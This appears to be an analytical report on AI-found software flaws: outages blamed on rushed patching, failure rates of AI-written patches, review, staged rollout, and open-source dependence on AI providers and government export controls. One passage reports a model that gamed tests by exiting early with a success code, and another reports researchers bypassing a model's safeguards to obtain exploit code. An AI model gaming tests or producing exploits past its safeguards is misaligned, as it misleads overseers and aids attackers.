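On 13 November the FAA stopped flights across the United States for over four hours, and airlines cancelled nearly 10,000. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). An upgrade from copper to fibre at a site in Arkansas had made the problem worse, and a flood of messages overwhelmed the network. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the new routers had kept working while old Cisco equipment failed (Burke, 2026, *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation*). HPE, which made the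 newly installed device, says the device worked exactly as configured.

The FAA was modernising its hardware, and its head, Brian Bedford, called the work "ordinary course-of-business stuff". Installing 68 similar devices had caused no problems. Bedford told Congress that a design flaw had gone unnoticed until three elements combined, and he compared the outage to others in 2010 and 2023. Both of those happened before AI models were finding flaws in large numbers.

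The other three operators gave much less detail. JPMorgan Chase blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system" for its outage on 16 November (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). The bank said this was "not a systemic issue", because other banks had slowdowns only in their transactions with Chase. It didn't say whether a recent patch had introduced the bug.

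The NSA said that some of its internal systems had degraded during "scheduled routine maintenance". *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the outage may have been linked to a series of software upgrades. Apple attributed its 17 November outage to an internal update, according to CBS News' *Apple says some services remain disrupted after outages caused by internal update*. Such upgrades and updates can include security patches, but also many other kinds of changes.

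### Whether hurried patching was to blame

Wall Street executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had caused the outages, according to a Washington Sun report described in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Sun's three unnamed sources said the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed the systems. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, made a similar argument in public.

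The sources may be right about some of the outages, but their account is second-hand and doesn't fit what the FAA and Microsoft have said about their own outages. It is also convenient for operators because it shifts some of the blame from their testing to the speed of AI.

The US government seemed to give two different answers. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the events "distinct" and "different in their causation", and officials said nothing indicated that they were related (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the disruptions to companies patching flaws "on much larger scale" than before (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). Rubio and Clayton both ruled out cyberattacks.

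Rubio's and Clayton's statements can both be true, because five organisations under the same pressure to patch could each make a different mistake. The finding that no single fault links the outages is therefore strong evidence against a shared faulty update, but only weak evidence against hurried patching.

According to Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about failing services, the timing was probably mostly coincidence. Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, reports that the site records a large outage, defined as more than 50,000 US reports about one company in a day, slightly more than once a week. The November week had four, and two other weeks in the past year had more. If such outages happen independently at a rate of 1.2 a week, a week with at least four will occur by chance once or twice a year, so a cluster of this size needs no common cause.

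Downdetector's figures for large outages have fallen since about 2022, leaving aside the pandemic years, and October 2026 was quiet even though Microsoft released a record number of patches that month. If hurried patching were causing many large outages, their number should have risen over several months, so this is some evidence against a large effect so far. But Downdetector relies on public complaints, so it would miss failures on internal networks like the NSA's and most trouble at small companies.

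No operator named a product that had also failed at another operator, so the November outages weren't a repeat of the CrowdStrike outage. Hurried security patches are still a possible cause at JPMorgan, the NSA and Apple, but are unlikely to be the cause at Microsoft and very unlikely at the FAA. None of the stated causes involved a fix written by AI.

### How often AI-written patches work

*Why LLMs Fail* (2026) examined how AI-written security patches go wrong by testing 319 patches for flaws in Java programs, checking whether each one compiled, removed the flaw and kept the program working.

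| Result | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the flaw and kept the program working | 79 | 24.8% |
| Kept the program working but left the flaw usable | 33 | 10.3% |
| Left the flaw usable and broke something | 164 | 51.4% |
| Other, nearly all of which didn't compile | 43 | 13.5% |

A project's ordinary tests should catch most of the 164 patches that left the flaw and broke something. The 33 that left the flaw but passed every functional test are more dangerous, because a project that relied on those tests would accept them. They make up 29% of the 112 patches that passed. For flaws in permissions, which control what each user may do, 35% of all patches passed the tests but left the flaw exploitable.

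The failure rate also depended heavily on the type of flaw. For flaws caused by unchecked input, 95% of the patches compiled but none removed the flaw. For a type involving XML files, fewer patches compiled, but 40% removed the flaw. The paper attributes the failures to a systematic gap in the models' reasoning about security. A project that asked the models to try again on an input-checking flaw might therefore keep getting wrong patches.

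Research on ordinary bug fixing has also found that test results can be misleading. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites a study in which 31% of the patches that passed SWE-bench, a standard programming benchmark, did so because the tests were weak. Another study it cites found that Llama 3.3, working alone, introduced about nine times as many new vulnerabilities as human developers did. In a third, a model learned during training to exit the test program early with a success code, so the tests never ran.

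These figures probably understate what the best systems can do in late 2026. Llama 3.3 came out in 2024, and a system that can test a patch against a working attack and try again should do much better than a model that gets only one attempt. For instance, automatic systems in the AI Cyber Challenge final patched 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found. Capital One's reviewers left most AI-written fixes unchanged, but reviewers can accept a patch that leaves the flaw exploitable.

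### The same wrong repair in many projects

Suppose a model patches the earlier picture-size flaw, in which width times height wraps round to a small number. It adds a check after the multiplication that rejects any picture larger than 100 million bytes. A tester tries a 60,000 by 60,000 picture. The product, 3.6 billion, fits in 32 bits, so the check correctly rejects the picture and the patch seems to work. But with a 65,536 by 65,537 picture, the product wraps round to 65,536 before the check, so the program accepts the picture and the attack still works.

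If an AI model makes the same mistake when patching 300 open-source projects, an attacker who notices it in one can search the others for the same line. Each public patch shows the attacker where to look, while the maintainers believe they have solved the problem. Their users may be worse off than if the vulnerability had stayed secret and unpatched.

A test that runs the original attack against the patched program would catch this mistake. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* uses such tests because a patch can closely resemble the correct one without removing the flaw. But an incomplete repair may block the original attack and leave a variation of it open. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) gives an example from PyYAML, a Python library for reading data files. An incomplete fix for one flaw left a way to run code, and the remaining flaw received its own CVE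 number in 2020.

People also write incomplete patches, but a model could make the same mistake in 300 projects at once, which their maintainers would be unlikely to do independently. The evidence for this comes from benchmarks, where a model fails repeatedly on certain types of flaw, and so far includes no known case in released software. Switching to a different model may not help much, since earlier tests found that models tend to succeed at patching the same flaws.

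### Staged rollout and rollback

The standard protection against a faulty update is a staged rollout. The supplier sends the update to a small share of machines first, then to larger groups if those machines keep working. If CrowdStrike had sent its rules to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged releases for these rules and given customers more control over when they receive them.

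The first group of machines to get an update has to resemble the rest. A group of small servers would have had the same weakness as Microsoft's load tests. Staging also works best for faults that appear quickly. Microsoft's July update could have passed through many stages over several weeks, because the defect caused trouble only in November, when several conditions coincided.

When a fault appears, the supplier can try a rollback, which restores the previous version. This was little use to CrowdStrike's customers once their machines had crashed. Microsoft couldn't quickly reverse a change it had made months earlier, so it had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour of the faulty code.

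Rolling back a security patch also restores the flaw it fixed, which attackers can now find by studying the patch. If a company installed 200 patches together and can't tell which one caused the trouble, it may have to restore 200 flaws to get its systems working again. Installing patches in smaller groups makes the faulty one easier to find, but leaves the flaws in the last group unpatched for longer.

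Delaying a patch is also dangerous. Suppose a patch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing every machine that installs it, and a crash does as much damage as a break-in. A company could install the patch everywhere at once, or it could install it on 1% of its machines today, 9% after one day and the other 90% after three days, stopping if the first group crashes.

With the staged plan, the average machine waits 2.79 days for its patch, but the expected share of machines that crash falls from 0.1% to 0.001%. Staging is worth the delay only if attackers would break into fewer than about one in 2,800 unpatched machines each day (0.099% divided by 2.79). The break-in rate may well be that low for a flaw in an office program on a private network. It is probably higher for a flaw that attackers are already using against every machine they can reach from the internet, and the company should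 patch those machines at once.

The calculation treats 1,000 crashes in one morning as no worse than 1,000 break-ins spread over a month. A hospital that would have to turn patients away if all its computers crashed should be more willing to wait before patching. But once the first machines have the patch, attackers can study it while the others are still unpatched.

### Independent review

Staged rollout can't catch a patch that runs without errors but leaves the flaw in place, because no machine will crash. Someone has to check that the patch fixes the flaw, preferably someone who wouldn't make the same mistake as its author.

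*Why LLMs Fail* reports 33 deceptive patches. If an unrelated reviewer wrongly approved 20% of them, about seven would get through. If the model that wrote them also reviewed them, and approved 90% because it repeated the reasoning behind them, about 30 would get through. These approval rates are invented, but CrowdStrike's checking program had the same problem. It relied on the same wrong assumption as the update it was checking, that the software would supply 21 values.

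A reviewer can also start from the flaw rather than the patch, and write new attacks before reading the author's explanation. For the picture program, the reviewer would ask which dimensions could make the reserved memory too small. A reviewer who asks this is more likely to try dimensions whose product wraps round than one who only checks whether the new line looks reasonable.

It is less clear how well human reviewers catch bad AI patches. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) describes a controlled experiment that used AI-written patches for four flaws in Java programs. The researchers kept only patches that passed tests for the flaw and that they had checked by hand. This is sensible for studying attitudes to working patches, but it can't measure how often reviewers would approve a patch that only appears to work.

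Thousands of reported flaws are already waiting for patches, and careful review takes time. Maintainers can save some of that time by requiring every AI-written patch to come with the original attack, several variations of it, and proof that all of them now fail. A machine can run those checks before a person reads any code. Maintainers can then concentrate on patches for permission flaws, which are especially likely to pass the ordinary tests and still be wrong.

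## Dependence on providers' goodwill and governments' permission

Volunteers who review patches for open-source projects often use AI models for free. The companies that provide this access can end it, and in June 2026 a US government order led one of them to switch off its two newest models for every customer worldwide.

### When use becomes dependence

Three things determine how much a user depends on an AI provider: what the user receives, how likely the supply is to stop, and how long a replacement would take. A company that buys office paper from one supplier doesn't depend on it, because another can deliver the next day.

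Users of the same service can differ in how much they depend on its provider, because some can switch to another provider and some can't. Suppose a bank and a volunteer project scan their code with the same model, and each year there is a 10% chance that the provider stops serving them for 90 days. The bank has a contract with a second provider and a harness that works with either model, so it can switch in five days. The project has a free subscription and no budget, so it has to wait 90 days. On average, the bank loses half a day of scanning a year (0.1 × 5) and the project loses nine days (0.1 × 90).

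Switching to another model works only if the new one finds the same flaws. In Semgrep's tests, other models matched or beat Mythos at finding missing permission checks but struggled with deep flaws in operating systems. The bank would have a replacement model after five days, but it might wait months for one that could find those deep flaws.

### What open-source projects receive

Anthropic made the largest offer in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, when it promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million in cash. The credits pay only for Mythos Preview, and they go to both open-source projects and companies such as Apple and JPMorganChase.

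OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that pays for security work on open-source software, received $2.5 million of the cash, and the Apache Software Foundation received the other $1.5 million. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) puts Apache's entire 2024 income at $2,379,402, so the donation was worth about 63% of a year's income. If Apache hires security staff with the money and Anthropic doesn't give again, Apache will have to find another donor or let the staff go. The Linux Foundation took in $292 million that year, so losing its share would have little effect.

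Individual maintainers can also apply for free access to models. The table lists Anthropic's main conditions and those of OpenAI's *Codex for Open Source*.

| Programme | What a maintainer gets | How long | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Open Source | A Claude Ultra subscription | Six months | 10,000 people |
| Codex for Open Source | ChatGPT Pro, and possibly credits and a code-scanning tool | Six months for ChatGPT Pro; the rest varies | OpenAI approves each applicant |

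According to *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers* (Willison, 2026), the subscription Anthropic gave away cost $200 a month when its programme launched in February. At that price, six months of access for 10,000 people would be worth $12 million. *Codex for Open Source* (Vaughan, 2026) puts OpenAI's credits at up to $25,000. If they all come out of OpenAI's $1 million open-source fund, the fund can pay for only 40 grants of that size.

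Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises much beyond the first six months. OpenAI's terms let it choose the benefits "in its sole discretion", and Anthropic originally planned to stop taking applications on 30 June, according to Dataconomy. When a free subscription ends, a volunteer who has come to rely on it has to pay $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, to keep it.

Providers also give away finished work. By November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and Google's CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes between April and October 2025. A provider can't take back a report, a patch or money it has already paid, but it can end subscriptions, credits and regular scans. Projects whose code changes every week therefore have more to lose than projects that rarely change.

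### The work that comes with free reports

In August 2026 the developers of OpenSSL said they were receiving roughly 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine, as Poireault reports. If each one takes two hours, the work has grown from 18 hours a month to 140, most of a full-time job.

More accurate finders may not reduce this workload. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief security architect, told Poireault that worthless reports used to be the main problem, but since spring 2026 it has been the number of genuine findings. A genuine report needs a patch, tests and a release, whereas a maintainer can close a false one after spotting the mistake in it.

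A flood of poor AI-written reports had already led Daniel Stenberg, in January 2026, to permanently end curl's rewards for people who reported real vulnerabilities. Suppose a reward is $500, and a careless AI-written report takes a minute to produce and has a 1% chance of earning it. The sender makes $5 per report on average. If each bad report takes half an hour to reject, the project spends about 50 hours on rejections for every reward it pays.

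Ending payments for vulnerability reports saved curl's team time, but it also removed a reason for skilled people to search the code in their own way. Rewards are one of the few ways a small project can attract people who search differently from the popular models. Easily produced AI reports can therefore make discovery less varied, even if no provider intends it.

Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw in FFmpeg's support for a video format from 1990s LucasArts games. FFmpeg's volunteers fixed it, but in autumn 2025 they objected publicly that one of the world's richest companies was using AI to find problems in a hobbyist's code and leaving unpaid people to repair them. Google's disclosure rules added to the pressure, because it announces within about a week that it has reported a flaw in a named product and normally publishes the details after the usual 90 days. FFmpeg wanted Google to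 send patches or money with its reports.

Google's defenders replied that the flaw was real and that the video format's age wouldn't stop attackers from exploiting it. This was a reasonable argument, since FFmpeg runs on many servers that accept files from strangers. But the dispute was mostly about who should pay for the repair, and FFmpeg had a strong case that Google should, since Google could afford it far more easily.

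GitHub and Microsoft took on more of the work themselves in a pilot of Microsoft's MDASH system, reducing thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). "Thousands" means at least 2,000, so the checks removed at least 95% of the findings. Without the checks, each project would have received an average of at least 333 findings instead of 16 or 17. At an hour each, one person would have needed at least eight weeks to review them instead of about two days.

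The filtering can throw out real flaws. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, models that rechecked their own findings discarded about a tenth of the real ones. A project that gets 16 good reports cannot tell how many real flaws the company left out. It comes to depend on the company's reviewers as well as its model, and reviewers are expensive to replace.

### Who chooses the projects

The company that pays for a scan usually decides what to scan. Anthropic chose Glasswing's members largely by how many people an attack on them could affect. Anthropic says the first group included few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware, and it added more of them on 2 June. Many operators in those industries therefore waited eight weeks longer than Apple or Google to join.

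The rules for free subscriptions also favour well-known software. At launch, an applicant had to be a main maintainer of a project with at least 5,000 stars (bookmarks by users) on GitHub or a million monthly downloads from NPM, the main library of JavaScript packages. A small C program that runs inside hospital pumps could easily have neither. Anthropic invited maintainers of software that others "quietly" depend on to apply anyway, but its staff then have to recognise that the software is important, and an abandoned project has nobody to apply.

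Choosing well would be difficult even for a neutral body. Six contributors to the Association for Computing Machinery's Technology Policy Council, whose article Zorz summarises, say that most institutions don't know how secure or well maintained their own software is. A software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a program, would help to find widely shared ones, but most open-source applications don't come with one. Even a complete list wouldn't show which components nobody maintains any more.

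### The White House objects to wider access

In late April 2026 Anthropic planned to add about 70 organisations to the roughly 50 that already had Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the White House opposed the plan because officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing down the government's own use. The NSA was already using the model. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that the White House adviser David Sacks was among the officials who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors.

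Just over a month later, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, more than twice the 70 that the White House had opposed adding. No existing user had lost access in the meantime, so the objection at most delayed access for the 70. Nobody has published an estimate of the vulnerabilities they would have found in that month.

The argument about capacity could come up again with any provider. When a provider's computers are fully in use, it can serve one defender only by making another wait, and a government that uses the model has reason to want to go first.

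### The EU agency's wait

The European Commission started asking for access to Mythos soon after Anthropic announced it. The two sides met four or five times without much progress, and Commission officials flew to San Francisco to press their case, according to The Next Web. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new model while the talks with Anthropic continued (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

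On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Glasswing. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* explained that this was an offer and that the two sides still had to agree on terms and a secure way to use the model. After the US order of 12 June, ENISA learned that it would not get access.

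The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) measures the three months from the model's release to selected partners in June. An insider cited in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* said that neither ENISA nor the UK's AI Security Institute had the newer Mythos 5.1 yet.

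The US order explains only part of this wait. The talks had already dragged on before it, and ENISA waited another ten weeks after the government lifted it. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA already had an alternative, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber. The delay shows how little say even a large public body has over when it gets a particular model, but it is weaker evidence that ENISA did its job worse during those three months.

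### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent it a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The ban applied "until further notice", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

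Americans also lost access, though the order didn't mention them. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models kept running.

| Users | What they lost | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone using Fable 5 | Fable 5 | 19 days, until 1 July |
| More than 100 approved US companies and agencies | Mythos 5 | About two weeks, until the government cleared them on 26 June |
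| Glasswing members without approval, including foreign ones | Mythos 5 | More than 18 days, with no return date when the controls ended |
| ENISA | The access it had been offered | Until about September |

Some early users kept the older Mythos Preview throughout. Cisco and Dragos, which protects industrial systems, confirmed that they still had it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. Anthropic didn't explain how it decided who could keep the preview, so a member couldn't know whether it would be the next to lose access.

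### Why the government acted

Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Officials feared that hostile users could do the same. They also said Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

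Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order kept very little from attackers, who could use one of those models instead, and defenders who wanted Fable 5 only for tasks like these could have switched too.

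The legal basis was doubtful. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but it applied the order to foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether a company exports a model by answering a customer's prompt, because the customer never sees the model's parameters or code. The government might reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. A legal technology company sued on 23 June. Four members of Congress also asked Lutnick to explain his evidence and his criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

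None of this helped users in time. A company facing criminal penalties will normally comply with an order before challenging it, and the controls ended a week after the lawsuit began. An order can therefore interrupt a service for weeks even if a court would eventually strike it down.

### What users lost in June

More than a hundred security experts, led by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the industrial security firm Nozomi Networks, argued that restricting defenders creates an imbalance because attackers don't follow the same rules (SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*). That imbalance would be a serious problem in a long interruption, but the one in June probably did little damage.

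Both models became unavailable only three days after release, so hardly anyone could have depended on them yet. Fable 5 was also of limited use for finding vulnerabilities, because it passed most cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8, which stayed available. Mythos 5 was more useful for this work, but only a few partners had access to it.

At the rate they were patching, open-source maintainers also had more than a year of work left in the backlog of Anthropic's reports from late May. An interruption does more harm to a company that is responding to a break-in or that scans its code before every release.

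A withdrawal in 2027 could be much worse, because by then companies may have built their release process around one model and dismissed the people whose work it took over. The June order shows how little warning they might get. SecureWorld's *Mythos 5 Export Ban Signals New Rules for AI Vulnerability Tools* advises companies to list every place where a model reviews or scans their code and plan how each review or scan would continue without it.

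A contract with another American provider wouldn't have been complete protection, because the same government can restrict both providers at once, however different their models are. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on 26 June, after a request from the administration, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. A foreign company that paid both providers would have found the newest models of both restricted in the same week.

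### After the controls

Fable 5 came back in July with a new safety filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. This made the model slightly less useful to people who fix flaws.

Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them and a large amount of computing power. It also said it would take part in the government's vulnerability clearinghouse. Earlier testing may prevent another sudden recall but could also make users wait longer for new models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes a "fragile truce" in which the government could still turn the models off again.

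The research firm Gartner noted that no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said, "It is never a good idea to have one option." Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described European frustration at depending on decisions in Washington.

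The order also made Chinese models more attractive. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, they could reportedly do most of what Fable 5 could, but not what Mythos 5 could. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that a company has already downloaded, so a user who mainly fears losing access may prefer a weaker open-weight model to a stronger one that can be withdrawn suddenly.

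### Public services can falter too

Free public services for tracking vulnerabilities have also had interruptions. On 15 April 2025 MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE catalogue for the US government, warned that its contract would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract for eleven months at the last moment, and the catalogue kept running.

Users lost nothing, but they learned that a system used worldwide depended on a single contract with one government. The catalogue would also have been hard to replace. Anyone can copy its entries, but if three successors had issued their own identifiers, a hospital might have had three names for one flaw and no easy way to tell that its supplier had already fixed it. Some of the programme's board members responded by announcing a foundation to make CVE less dependent on the US government.

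The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has cut back its work on the US National Vulnerability Database. NIST adds information to CVE entries, such as a severity score and a list of affected products, which scanning tools use to match flaws to the software a company runs. In April 2026 it said it would focus this work on flaws that attackers already exploit and on flaws in software the federal government uses or in certain critical software. Other flaws stay in the database but may never get the extra information.

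NIST had been struggling with its backlog since early 2024, and by 2025 the number of CVEs published each year was about 2.6 times the 2020 figure. AI finders have since made the backlog much harder to clear, but they can't have been the main cause of a decision that came one week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Large companies can make up for the cutback by paying a firm such as VulnCheck or using the severity scores that vendors publish. A small hospital that uses a free scanning tool may stop seeing some of the flaws that affect it. As with free AI scans, the users who pay nothing find it hardest to replace the service.

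Public funding therefore doesn't guarantee continuity, but users could manage the weakening of the two public services more easily than the disruption to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. NIST published its new priorities, so users could work out which flaws it would neglect, and the CVE data stayed public throughout. Anthropic's customers had no notice and couldn't keep copies of the models.

### Why providers might keep helping

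AI companies need secure open-source software. They run their models on Linux servers, write much of their code in Python, and serve customers over connections encrypted by libraries such as OpenSSL. A serious flaw in any of these could expose a provider's systems, so providers have a good reason to keep paying for scans and patches even if they get no credit for it. Google has run its free OSS-Fuzz service since 2016, which suggests that this kind of motive can last.

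Self-interest gives a provider less reason to pay for a repair when several companies use the same software. Suppose a repair costs $200,000 and is worth $100,000 to each of five providers. Together they would gain $300,000 after paying for it, but each would lose money by paying alone, so all five may wait for somebody else to do it. A provider can also repair its private copy of a library without sending the patch to the maintainers, which protects the provider but leaves everyone else exposed. Self-interest also can't prevent interruptions that a provider doesn't choose, such as the one in June, when Anthropic wanted to keep serving its customers.

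Some software hardly matters to the providers. They don't run factory controllers or hospital laboratory systems, and they don't need the outdated programs that other organisations still use. They do sell to companies that use such software, and Anthropic's addition of power, water and healthcare organisations in June shows that its interest goes beyond its own servers. But those organisations had staff who could negotiate access and meet its security requirements. If a small program has no active maintainer and its users don't know they have it, finding its flaws wouldn't protect a provider or bring it customers.

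## Finding methods that fail differently

An organisation that doesn't want to depend on one provider needs a second way to find flaws. A second finder is useful only for the flaws it catches that the first one misses. The runner-up on a benchmark may add little despite its high score, because the score counts every flaw it catches, and the first finder has already caught most of those.

In the program with 1,000 flaws, a sixth run of the first model reduced the remaining flaws only from 66 to 61, while a weaker method that missed half of all flaws, hard and ordinary alike, reduced them to 33. A specialised tool that finds half of the 100 hard flaws and none of the ordinary ones would detect only 5% of the program's flaws overall, but it would also find 33 of the remaining 66.

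Comparing methods by their cost per flaw can mislead in the same way. Suppose a run of the model costs $100 and a run of the weaker method costs $500. On a program nobody has scanned, the model finds 800 flaws at about 13 cents each, and the weaker method finds 500 at a dollar each. After five runs of the model, a sixth would cost about $19 per new flaw, while running the weaker method instead would cost about $15.

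### Why the top score may be the wrong guide

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested seven models on 150 code samples, 78 of which contained a flaw. A specialised security model came first, with 87.3% of its answers correct, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came fifth, with 75.3%. Sonnet missed only 6 of the flaws, while the specialised model missed 12, but Sonnet scored lower because it raised 31 false alarms and the specialised model raised 7. A company that can easily check reports might prefer Sonnet. All seven models got some of the same samples wrong, so no choice among them would have helped with those.

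A system's score on a single benchmark can also depend on the scoring rules. Microsoft's vulnerability finder, MDASH, scored 96% in August on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws. Suleyman and Gallot (2026) explain in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* that this score counts any input that crashes the program. The score falls to 90.4% if the crash must come from a flaw on the benchmark's list, and to 86.3% if the system may submit only one input per task. Microsoft's chart puts four rival models between 83.2% and 85.6%. If those scores follow the strictest rule, Microsoft's lead is less than one point rather than about ten.

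### What two finders can share

Ghanem lists six things that two finders can have in common: their training data, the model they descend from, the provider's training procedure, the harness, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Switching to another provider changes the training procedure and, in part, the model they descend from. The table compares the options for a second search on the main items in this list.

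| Second search | Training data | Model | Harness | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model again | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Same model, new harness | Same | Same | Different | May differ |
| Another provider's model, same harness | Largely the same | Different, unless distillation links them | Same | Same |
| Fuzzing or static analysis | None | None | Different | Different |
| Formal proof written by a model | Same for writing the proof, none for checking it | Same for writing, none for checking | Different | Different |
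| Human researcher working alone | None | None | None | Different |

### A model from another provider

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes the company's MDASH system, which uses several models together and works in five stages. MDASH first maps the code and works out where an attacker could get in. Specialised agents then search for flaws, and a second group of agents argues for and against each finding. The system then merges duplicates and finally builds an input that triggers the flaw. One leading model does the heaviest reasoning, smaller distilled models handle much of the debate, and a second leading model gives an independent view. If one model flags a flaw and another can't refute it, MDASH treats the finding as more credible.

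That debate reduces false alarms but doesn't look for flaws the first model missed. Suppose model A finds 80% of the flaws in a program. If model B only judges A's findings and approves 90% of the real ones, the two together report 72% of the flaws. If B searches the code itself and also finds 80%, independently of A, they find 96%. A company that buys a "multi-model" product should ask whether the second model can add findings or only reject them.

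It should also ask how many models look at each piece of code. Microsoft now gives up to 90% of MDASH's tasks to a small model of its own, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, and only the hardest to GPT-5.4. According to Suleyman and Gallot, this costs half as much as Microsoft's best previous combination. But when each task goes to only one model, no other model checks its work.

MDASH's results are strong, but the samples are small. Microsoft tested it on StorageDrive, an unpublished driver that the company uses in job interviews, and MDASH found all 21 planted flaws with no false alarms. It also rediscovered 27 of 28 old flaws in a Windows logging component and all 7 in the main networking component. A finder that misses 13% of flaws would still find all 21 in StorageDrive about one time in twenty. Microsoft warns that the results on old flaws don't predict how many future ones MDASH will find. The tests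 also don't separate the benefit of using several models from that of the stages and the more than 100 specialised agents.

A later experiment comes closer. By June MDASH had failed on only 52 CyberGym tasks, and Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) traces each failure to a stage. The search missed the flaw in 8 tasks, the debating agents wrongly rejected it in 10, and in the other 34 the system couldn't build an input that triggered it. Microsoft then retried the 52 tasks with newer OpenAI models for the search. The system solved 19 when Claude Opus 4.6 built the inputs, 21 when GPT-5.5 built them, and 23 when GPT-5.5-Cyber did.

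In one of the 52 tasks, the old models had reported only a vague "risk" if some cleanup code freed a piece of memory, and the debating agents rejected the finding. GPT-5.5 identified the line that freed the memory. In another task, involving audio files, only GPT-5.5-Cyber succeeded, by monitoring one value inside the program and repeatedly changing the file until that value went above 128.

Part of the gain came from using newer models rather than different providers, and Microsoft reports no simple rerun of the old models, though a rerun might have solved a few more tasks by luck. The totals also don't show how many tasks both models solved. Claude solved 19 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 21, so together they solved between 21 and 40. A buyer choosing a second model needs the actual number. CyberGym also gives the system a description of each flaw, so it is a poor test of finding flaws without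 one.

### The same model in another harness

Switching to a new harness requires no new contract and can change a model's results a great deal. Galea Curmi and Wilde gave four models either a minimal prompt or the full instructions of their harness, DeepSec, which include a table of flaw types and advice on false alarms. With the full instructions, GLM-5.1 found 71.5 confirmed security flaws per run, up from 30.5 with the minimal prompt, though the cost of a run rose from about $13 to $71. GPT-5.5 improved only from 80 flaws to 86.5.

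Adding a map of the program's function calls to the full instructions helped only Gemma, the smallest model. GLM-5.1 dropped to 42. Results varied widely between runs, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a harness that suits one model can hold back another. A company that runs its second model in a harness built for the first may wrongly conclude that the second model is weak.

A new harness can find more flaws without finding different ones. The best sign that a new harness does find different flaws is the 65 findings that all the study's main runs missed, which probably came from these experiments. A flaw that MDASH found in Windows suggests why the harness can make this difference. Two parts of a program both freed the same piece of memory because each was written as if it were the owner. The mistake spanned six source files, and the clearest evidence for it was code elsewhere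 that handled the same situation correctly. A harness that shows the model one file at a time would hide both the mistake and that evidence.

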